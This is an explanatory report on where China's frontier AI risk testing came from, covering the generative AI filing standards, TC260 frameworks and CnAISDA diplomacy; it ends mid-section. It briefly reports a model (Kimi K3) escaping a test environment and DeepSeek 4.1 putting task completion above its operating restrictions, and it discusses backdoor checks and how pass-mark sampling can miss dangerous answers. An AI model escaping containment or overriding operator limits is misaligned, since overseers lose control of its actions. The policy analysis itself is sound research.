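# Chinese AI Safety Commitments and Standards, and Where China's Frontier Risk Testing Came From

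## What frontier risk testing is and who does it in China

Frontier risk testing means testing the most capable AI models for abilities or tendencies that could lead to catastrophic harm, such as help with weapons, serious cyberattacks or escape from human control. Since 2023 Chinese regulators, standards bodies, laboratories and companies have named these dangers in official documents and promised to test for them, and some have run the tests. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the national security risks from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose models have strong coding and reasoning abilities. These developers release their models with open weights, so anyone, in China or abroad, can download the trained models and run them on their own machines.

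It is less clear why Chinese institutions took up this kind of testing. The reason matters because testing that grew out of domestic regulation would probably survive a collapse of talks between Beijing and Washington, while testing that companies adopted to reassure foreign governments might not.

### A threat, a task, a threshold and a decision

The main tool is the dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. Suppose the threat is a criminal gang with little technical skill that wants to shut off a city's water. Evaluators build a copy of a water company's network, with the kinds of flaws real networks have, on machines cut off from the internet. They give the model ordinary hacking tools, instruct it to reach the computer that controls the pumps, and let it try twenty times. Before the first attempt, they write down that they will treat the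 model as dangerous if it gets there without human help in more than two runs. The developer also agrees beforehand to publish the weights if the model stays below that threshold, and otherwise to withhold them, try to remove the ability, and test again.

The numbers here are invented, but the order matters because a developer with a launch date will be tempted to find the score tolerable if it sets the threshold after seeing it. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time.

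The United States set up a partial version of this by executive order in June 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, national security agencies lead classified tests for advanced cyber abilities, use them to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", and ask developers for up to 30 days of access before release. The order therefore includes a threat, a task and a threshold, but the decision is weak because participation is voluntary.

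Some frontier risk tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it deceives its operators or ignores limits they have set. For example, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute but did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

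A content-safety test, by contrast, checks whether a model's answers contain material that Chinese rules forbid. Developers must go through one as part of filing, the registration and security assessment for public generative AI services. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, describes assessors asking the model a bank of questions based on a list of risks, which includes violations of "core socialist values", discriminatory content and commercial violations. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that standards writers have increasingly built political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI.

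Whether a chatbot refuses forbidden political questions doesn't show whether it can hack into a water company. A third kind of test, which falls between political tests and tests of dangerous abilities, checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports one from a major state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. That test is closer to frontier risk than a political question bank is, but it measures whether a model will help with an attack, not whether it is able to.

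The gap is wide for open-weight models because users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, now calls itself Z.ai. When it announced GLM-5.3, the company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

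### One word for safety and security

Chinese documents blur this distinction further, because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". It appears three times in the first sentence of Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest national framework on AI risk. English translations use "security" in the names of the cybersecurity standards committee that issued the framework and the national cybersecurity week where it was issued, but "safety" in the framework's title, "AI Safety Governance Framework". Translators don't always choose the same word for AI *anquan*, either. Concordia AI noted that when the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight of it in July 2024, the official English text used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". Jeffrey Ding uses "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance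 Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

The word *anquan* is very broad. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* summarises an article by the minister of state security on building an *anquan* barrier for AI, which lists six risks. The first is hostile forces using AI-generated content to spread political rumours, and the second is AI-driven cyberattack. Later items include leaks of sensitive data through foreign AI products and other countries' use of export restrictions to hold back their rivals. Only the cyberattack item is close to what a dangerous capability evaluation would measure. Readers can therefore learn little from a Chinese announcement of "AI *anquan* testing" until they know which risks the testers looked at and how.

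"Control" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks "loss of control" (失控), which Xi Jinping used in a July 2026 speech, probably refers to AI systems running amok, but she doubts that China's leaders have in mind the same risks as the international AI safety community.

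### From words to practice

Four steps lead from words to practice: naming a risk, promising to test for it, running the test, and acting on the result. Some of these steps are much more demanding than others.

Naming a risk creates almost no obligation. China's second national framework, of September 2025, named the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not a binding regulation. Signing a commitment creates slightly more obligation, because others can hold the signatory to it. Zhipu signed the international Seoul commitments in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed domestic commitments in December 2024. Concordia AI found that the domestic commitments had no defined timeline.

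Running the test takes staff, computing power and time before a launch, and there is little public record of Chinese companies doing it. The research firm SemiAnalysis went through 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The share of models with published results is a poor measure of frontier risk testing. It may be too low, because companies may have kept some tests private and because the count goes back to 2021 and includes many models too weak to need them. It may also be too high, because a published "safety" result need not concern a catastrophic risk.

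Acting on a test result is the hardest step, because it can mean giving up a product or part of one. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations of flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The headline of *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay in publishing them to cybersecurity risk. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

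The steps need not come in order. A company can test without having promised anything, or weaken a model because a new rule is coming, even if no test has shown a need to. Tencent made its cuts after the government proposed an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, so it may have made them because of the proposed ban rather than a test result.

### Who does the testing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) heads one of two lines of authority in the Chinese state. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC runs the filing system and guides TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which writes most of China's AI safety standards and issues the national frameworks.

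The other starts at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests models, sits under MIIT. The ministry also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body that organised the December 2024 commitments. CAICT's testing is partly a service to companies. They register a model, and CAICT evaluates it, issues certificates and publicises the results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. Much state-led work in this area has little to do with catastrophe. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark, or standard set of tests, for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

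The two lines overlap in places. When TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, one of its vice-chairs came from CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In Asia Society's reading, no state body has both expertise in evaluating frontier models and the authority to act on what it finds. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions and does not fill this gap. It does no testing itself, though several of its members do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence "a pivotal moment" for the country's frontier AI governance.

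One of those members is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute led by Zhou Bowen, who also chairs the TC260 working group. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks.

Universities do much of the research. Concordia AI counted 24 Chinese groups with sustained output on frontier safety at the end of 2024, up from 11 in May, and university laboratories accounted for most of the growth. Some senior academics, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, have signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet.

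Developers are best placed to test early because they have a model before anyone else does. The nine in the SemiAnalysis count are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. A few private testers have also appeared. One of them, Fangcun AI, published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 that found cases where the model prioritized finishing its task over its operating restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

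Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, works with most of these institutions and with foreign ones. It runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates models independently of their developers. Much of what English-language readers know about the subject also comes from Concordia AI. Because it takes part in the events it describes, its reports are more reliable for dates and names than for the influence of groups like itself.

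### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative | Asia Society |
| March 2024 | IDAIS scientists agree on five red lines in Beijing | Concordia AI |
| April 2024 | AIIA and CAICT launch the AI Safety Benchmark | Concordia AI |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold AI talks in Geneva | Asia Society |
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments | Concordia AI |
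| 15–18 July 2024 | The party's Central Committee calls for AI safety oversight | Concordia AI |
| September 2024 | TC260 issues its first AI Safety Governance Framework | Asia Society |
| December 2024 | AIIA announces the commitments of 17 companies | Concordia AI |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA appears in public around the Paris AI summit | Asia Society |
| July 2025 | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish their framework | Asia Society |
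| 15 September 2025 | TC260 issues Framework 2.0 | Asia Society |
| 10 February 2026 | CAICT releases AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Concordia AI |
| 20 March 2026 | TC260 announces its AI safety working group | Concordia AI |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; a new AI dialogue follows | Asia Society |
| 17–20 July 2026 | World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Xi as keynote speaker | DigiChina |
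| August 2026 | Z.ai opens the weights of GLM-5.3 | Ding and Anderson |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 issues Framework 3.0 | Xinhua |
| 16 October 2026 | The Commerce Ministry publishes draft export controls that cover AI | Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) |
| November 2026 | Tencent releases Hy4 with reduced cyber functions | Ding and Anderson |

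### Four explanations and the evidence that could separate them

On the state-channels account, frontier risk testing grew out of China's regulators, standards committees and ministry testing bodies, which extended a system they had built for other purposes to cover catastrophic risks. On the diplomacy account, officials and companies came to name these risks and make promises about them because Beijing wanted to be heard, and to lead, in global AI governance. On the safety-community account, scientists and organisations in regular contact with foreign colleagues brought in the concepts and test methods. Sceptics answer that the pledges changed little, and that the testing that does exist came about because Chinese models became capable enough to do harm.

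People close to the subject tend to combine these explanations. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the change in Beijing's thinking largely to the technology, but also to groups within China that raised the issue and had some success with the leadership. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group ties the shift both to Chinese models approaching the frontier and to the demands of credible global leadership.

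The Commerce Ministry's draft of October 2026 came too late to have caused Z.ai to hold back its weights before August. But the press was already reporting in July that restrictions on Chinese open models were coming, so the expectation of restrictions could still have influenced Z.ai's decision.

Shared wording can show borrowing when it is specific. The IDAIS scientists' red lines were autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception, and a later Chinese document with the same list in similar words would probably have borrowed from them. Stock official phrases are much weaker evidence. Sheehan and Singer judge that Framework 2.0 had a mainly domestic audience, even though TC260 presents its frameworks as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which would fit the diplomacy account.

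The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research, includes Zhou Bowen, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. This is good evidence of contact, but it does not show which way influence ran. Zhou also holds a chair at TC260, so his involvement fits the state-channels account as well. A critic quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says that Beijing often sent diplomats without technical AI expertise to the earlier government talks, which makes those talks an unlikely route for test methods.

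The funding for this testing is harder to trace. A laboratory under contract to a ministry, a laboratory with a foreign grant, and a company that wants a certificate to show its customers all have different reasons to test.

Test methods may be the best evidence of where China's frontier risk testing came from, because others can compare an evaluation's recorded tasks, scoring and thresholds with earlier work. A Chinese evaluation that reuses a foreign set of tasks draws on foreign research. But the reuse doesn't show that meetings, dialogues or go-betweens played a part, since anyone can download a published benchmark without meeting the people who wrote it.

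## The case for state channels: the generative AI filing system

The case for state channels rests first on the order of events. When Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, Chinese rules had for nine months required companies to assess public chatbots before release. The CAC could hold a product back, and TC260 had specified what to test, how many questions to ask and what score to reach. On this view, nobody had to import the idea of pre-release testing, and officials who began to worry about weapons or runaway systems only had to add those risks to the list of things to test.

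The filing routine predates the chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Han Kun, begins its account with rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022 and covered news feeds, short-video apps and search rankings. A provider whose algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people had to file it with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (machine-generated text, voices, images and virtual people) extended algorithm filing to the companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

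The CAC and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. As under the earlier rules, the duty to undergo assessment falls on public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people.

### From self-assessment to approval

A company first assesses itself or hires an outside agency to do so. The assessor samples the training data, questions the model, and marks each requirement in the standard as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review must all sign the report.

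The file then goes to the regulator. Concordia AI, drawing on a Chinese consulting company and other analysts, reports that companies must give cyberspace officials access to the model before deployment so that the officials can check its performance themselves. The provincial office and the national CAC must both approve. Concordia AI compares this process to a licensing regime. Much less is public about the officials' own tests than about the self-assessment, which follows a published text.

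Applications that only call a filed model through an interface go through a lighter process and register with the local cyberspace office. They must display the underlying model's name and filing number to users.

The system has grown quickly. Companies had filed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. These figures do not count models or developers, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, but they do mean that provincial offices and the CAC have taken more than a thousand services through the procedure.

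### What the standard tests

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not specify the details. TC260 supplied them on 29 February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. It appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

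Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's health
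- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine or automatic control, namely inaccurate answers and useless ones

The company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. A third holds at least 500 that it should answer, including questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The company must update the first two banks at least once a month.

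| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by keyword filter or classifier | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
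| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

These numbers were already in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (October 2023). The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark for answers in its main text but moves the marks for refusals to an appendix "for reference". GB/T denotes a recommended standard, so the compulsion comes from the filing procedure that the standard supports. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts on companies that release new models so quickly.

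The company knows the threshold before it starts, and officials can refuse approval. The filing system therefore had early versions of two elements of a frontier risk test, the threshold and the decision. It is weaker on the threat and the task, as the arithmetic of the pass marks shows.

### A model that passes

Suppose a company has exactly 2,000 questions in its main bank and draws 1,000 at random. Its model gives 930 answers that contain none of the 31 risks, so it scores 93% and passes. It would still have passed with 30 more bad answers.

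Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 questions ask how to make poisons at home, and the company has classified them as endangering other people's health. About ten will turn up in the draw. Two models could both score 93%, with 70 bad answers each. One refuses all ten poison questions, and its bad answers are insults and copied song lyrics. The other provides a working recipe all ten times and gives bad answers to 60 of the harmless-looking questions.

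The refusal test is stricter, but it has the same flaw. A company that writes the minimum number of questions for one risk, such as promotion of terrorism, will have 50 on it among the 2,000 in the main bank and 20 among the 500 that the model should refuse. A model that gets all of these wrong and everything else right will score about 97.5% on the first test and 96% on the second, so it will usually pass both. The officials' own tests might catch the failure, but the published pass marks don't require anyone to check each category separately.

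An average is a reasonable measure when the harm from each bad answer is small and adds up, as with rude replies. For a catastrophic risk, the worst answer matters much more than the average, since a single usable route to a nerve agent may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Random sampling is also bad at finding rare failures. If one prompt in a thousand draws out something dangerous, a random sample of a thousand prompts has more than one chance in three of missing it. If the sample does catch one dangerous answer, that answer lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

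In a dangerous capability evaluation, by contrast, a few successes at one harmful task are enough to cause alarm. Better questions alone would not make the filing test a capability evaluation, because it would still measure whether a model refuses rather than what it can do.

### One sentence on long-term risks

TC260-003 mentions catastrophic risks once, in a sentence of its general provisions. TC260 wrote that providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, self-replicate and self-modify, and focus on AI's possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

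TC260 uses "shall" for requirements, so the sentence is formally an obligation, but it doesn't require testing. It is in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. Self-replication and malware are not among the 31 risks, and TC260 set no questions, sample or pass mark for them. A company could ignore the sentence and still report that it fully met the requirements.

The sentence is absent from the October 2023 draft but appears in the February 2024 version. By 17 May 2024 it was gone again, missing from the first public draft of the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). The final version also omits it.

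The first half of this history gives the state-channels account some support. TC260's list overlaps with the red lines that the IDAIS scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, covering deception, replication, weapons and cyberattack, but TC260 published first, so it cannot have copied the Beijing statement. The drafters could still have encountered these ideas earlier, since the ideas were already circulating abroad and the drafters came from institutions that follow foreign research closely, including Tsinghua, Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu.

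The second half does not fit the account well. If new risks only had to be added to an existing system, TC260 had a chance to add these, but it removed them. A charitable reading is that the committee divided the work. The May 2024 draft describes its subject as the key issues that generative AI services "currently face", and four months later TC260 included catastrophic risks in its first AI Safety Governance Framework. But the framework is not binding, and only the documents limited to content had pass marks.

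Technical difficulty is not a full explanation, because the authorities did add other new risks. The final GB/T 45654-2025 requires regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and requires assessors to check the inspection records. TC260-003 had no such requirement. GB/T 45654-2025 also added rules for models that run on a phone rather than a server. The filing system has since expanded to cover services that simulate human companions, after special rules for them took effect in July 2026. One of the 133 services filed in September and October was of this type, and three ran on phones. The system can therefore take on new risks, and whether it does depends on what the regulators are worried about.

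### The objection about content

The obvious objection is that the filing system is censorship presented as safety. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, describe the Interim Measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, "particularly those concerning information content safety and security". CSET is blunter in its note on the 2024 draft standard, which it says mainly keeps AI systems from producing what the Communist Party finds objectionable. On this view, a thousand approvals represent a thousand content-safety tests, which have nothing to do with frontier risk testing.

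That is mostly right as a description of the 31 risks. The best reply is that the filing system still left China with people who test models for a living, routines for testing before release, and a regulator that companies have to obey.

The people are the easiest link to trace. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a tool that generates frontier risk tests automatically, built by a Fudan University team around Yang Min, a dean of computer science. This is very probably the same Yang Min listed among the main drafters of both TC260-003 and the 2025 standard, since Fudan is among the drafting organisations of both. The overlap is consistent with people moving from standards work into frontier testing, but it could equally reflect a computer scientist who would have done both anyway.

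The skills transfer to frontier risk testing less well than the people do. Someone who can judge whether an answer insults a heroic martyr can't necessarily judge whether a synthesis route would work, and a bank of 2,000 questions doesn't help build a simulated network for a model to attack. The skills that do transfer are more routine: drawing samples, keeping records, and updating a question bank every month.

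The filing system's routines are more useful for managing frontier risks. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China already has to schedule time for testing and give officials access before the launch. TC260-003 also requires a new in-house assessment after important model updates, which matters for frontier risks because a new version can have abilities that the old one lacked. The October 2023 draft would also have required companies to file again after such updates, but TC260 dropped that requirement from the final text. A company can therefore file a weak model and then upgrade it, relying on its own assessment.

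In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services that offers one small example of a cyber risk being handled as a content risk. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), the guide lists the sharing of hacking or data-theft techniques as an example of a content-security incident. Providers are to report serious incidents to the regulator at once if, for instance, they happen five times within 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains. This roughly fits the state-channels account, which predicts that new risks will be added as examples under existing categories that already carry a reporting duty. The addition is very small, though. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide and nothing on loss of control.

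### How far the legal leverage reaches

The strongest argument for state channels is their legal leverage. American developers can decline the pre-release tests set up in June 2026, but a Chinese company that refuses to comply with the CAC cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public.

The regulator also punishes violations. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other abuses of AI. In Shanghai, the local cyberspace office directed 15 large platforms in a clean-up that took more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline by June. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a new campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. According to Mondaq, the 2025 penalties concentrated on content and on missing filings or registrations. The CAC has real power over companies,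 but it has used that power for the purposes one would expect from the 31 risks.

The filing requirement, however, depends on whether a service has an audience it could influence, not on the model's abilities. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, notes that internal research and systems used only by a company's own staff generally fall outside the regime. A small poetry app with a fine-tuned model may therefore have to file, while a laboratory running a far more capable model on its own servers may not have to.

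The same gap exists for open weights, where it is more serious because the leading Chinese developers release their models this way. In 2025, a group of Chinese legal scholars and company experts wrote in *Science* that the country's rules concentrate on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They considered this good for innovation, but they also acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommended more caution at the frontier. According to Concordia AI, the group included the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, and both names are on the list of drafters of GB/T 45654-2025.

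Another set of rules partly covers the research stage. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before the work goes ahead. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The 2025 draft included highly autonomous decision-making systems among them. Like filing, ethics review is compulsory and did not come from the Seoul commitments. It happens earlier than filing, but reviewing a project plan does not test the system.

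Turning the filing system into frontier risk testing would take more than adding new risks to it. Regulators would have to write new tasks, replace average scores with thresholds for single dangerous abilities, and require filing for the release of model weights too. China already has a regulator, a duty to submit to assessment and a power to refuse approval, which are the hard parts to create in most countries. The filing system explains well why Chinese companies accept that the state may examine a model before launch, but much less well why anyone in China began to test for self-replication or help with weapons.

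### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The legal basis last changed when China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. The amended version has applied since 1 January 2026. The Interim Measures cite the law in their first article as one of the statutes that authorize them, according to Digital Policy Alert's translation.

A new article on AI, Article 20, commits the state to supporting research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in managing cybersecurity. This is the first time the law underlying the filing system has made evaluating AI risks a task of the state.

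Article 20 is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the government will foster. Concordia AI concludes that the article creates no new binding duties for developers and doesn't address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. If the CAC wanted to make dangerous capability evaluations part of filing, it could now cite Article 20 as support, but the article doesn't require the CAC to add them.

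## The case for international diplomacy

The filing system let Chinese officials examine models before launch but gave them little reason to look for catastrophic risks. According to the diplomacy explanation, that reason came from abroad. From late 2023, other governments' discussions of international AI rules were partly about catastrophic risks. Chinese officials who wanted to be heard had to join those discussions, and they soon needed an institution to represent China in them.

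China's government wanted to shape those rules before catastrophic risk became a concern. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that the country would "actively participate in global governance of AI", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

### The Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). In the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China asked other countries to "promote the establishment of a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". It also called for governments to manage AI in tiers and categories, for developers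 to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

Risk levels imply thresholds, but the ministry did not define the levels, say who would do the testing, or name a capability to test for.

Two weeks after the announcement, at Bletchley Park, China joined the United States, more than two dozen other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility to test and evaluate them. China's Initiative had called for testing without mentioning catastrophe, and the declaration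 connected the two. This is good evidence that a foreign summit widened what Chinese officials were willing to sign, but the summit can't have produced China's call for testing, which came first.

Some of the Initiative's wording came from Chinese domestic policy. Singer and colleagues trace the demand that AI stay "always under human control" to ethical norms that the Ministry of Science and Technology published in 2021. They also note that the Interim Measures of July 2023 called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, and the Initiative contains the same formula. In these passages, Chinese diplomats were taking domestic policy abroad, whereas the case for diplomacy depends on ideas having come into China from abroad.

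### An empty seat

The diplomacy account explains institutions better than wording. At Bletchley the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models. Other governments followed, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 a group of them agreed to build a network of such institutes. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, its ten members did not include China, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina could not determine whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had moved too slowly, but concluded that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

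The group's members were institutes, so Beijing had to name one if it wanted to join. Because the members ran joint testing exercises, a credible candidate needed people who could test models. Chinese scientists who had been warning about dangerous AI could now offer the government something it wanted for foreign policy reasons.

The events that followed fit this explanation well. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, traced the first open enthusiasm for a Chinese institute to a June 2024 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role over the next few months. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He also leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance,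 which appears to evaluate Chinese models.

Zeng's institute may be the best evidence that diplomacy led to testing. It runs tests in China, and competition for a place abroad seems to have encouraged its creation. But it was not listed as a founding member when the national network finally appeared.

### The network that China launched in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its first public event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Its eight founders are two universities (Tsinghua and Peking), four research institutes (BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation) and two bodies under MIIT (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). Singer and colleagues were surprised to see the China Center for Information Industry Development included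 because it had done little on AI. They suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

CnAISDA describes its task on its website as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world". The site was only in English, and the network's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented the network to foreigners as China's equivalent of their safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the network still had no staff or budget of its own months after its launch. Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

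CnAISDA was still not testing models itself in mid-2026, according to Asia Society. When the party's Central Committee called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, many observers expected a Chinese institute with testing duties. AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris was more demanding in English than in Chinese, which shows how much the foreign audience mattered. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reproduce alongside it, proposes early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A threshold is more demanding because it would commit someone to measuring a model against it.

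Diplomacy alone is a weaker explanation for why the document mentioned existential risk. By early 2025, international attention had moved away from the subject. France and India had announced their own institutes that January without discussing loss of control, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Officials who only wanted to match their hosts could have left it out. It more likely stayed in because the network's leading figures, including Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, had been warning about it for years. Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, while many of its experts were genuinely worried.

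CnAISDA has since paid more attention to testing, at least in its discussions. In July 2025 Chinese companies reissued their December 2024 commitments under its name, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, though DeepSeek did not take part. A year later CnAISDA organised a private session on evaluation during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people came, including members of British, American, Singaporean and Indian delegations, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Yao described his Tsinghua team's benchmarks and its work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading AI safety capability. CnAISDA's member institutions had done this work themselves, and the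 session let them present it to foreign delegations.

### The Action Plan and mutual recognition

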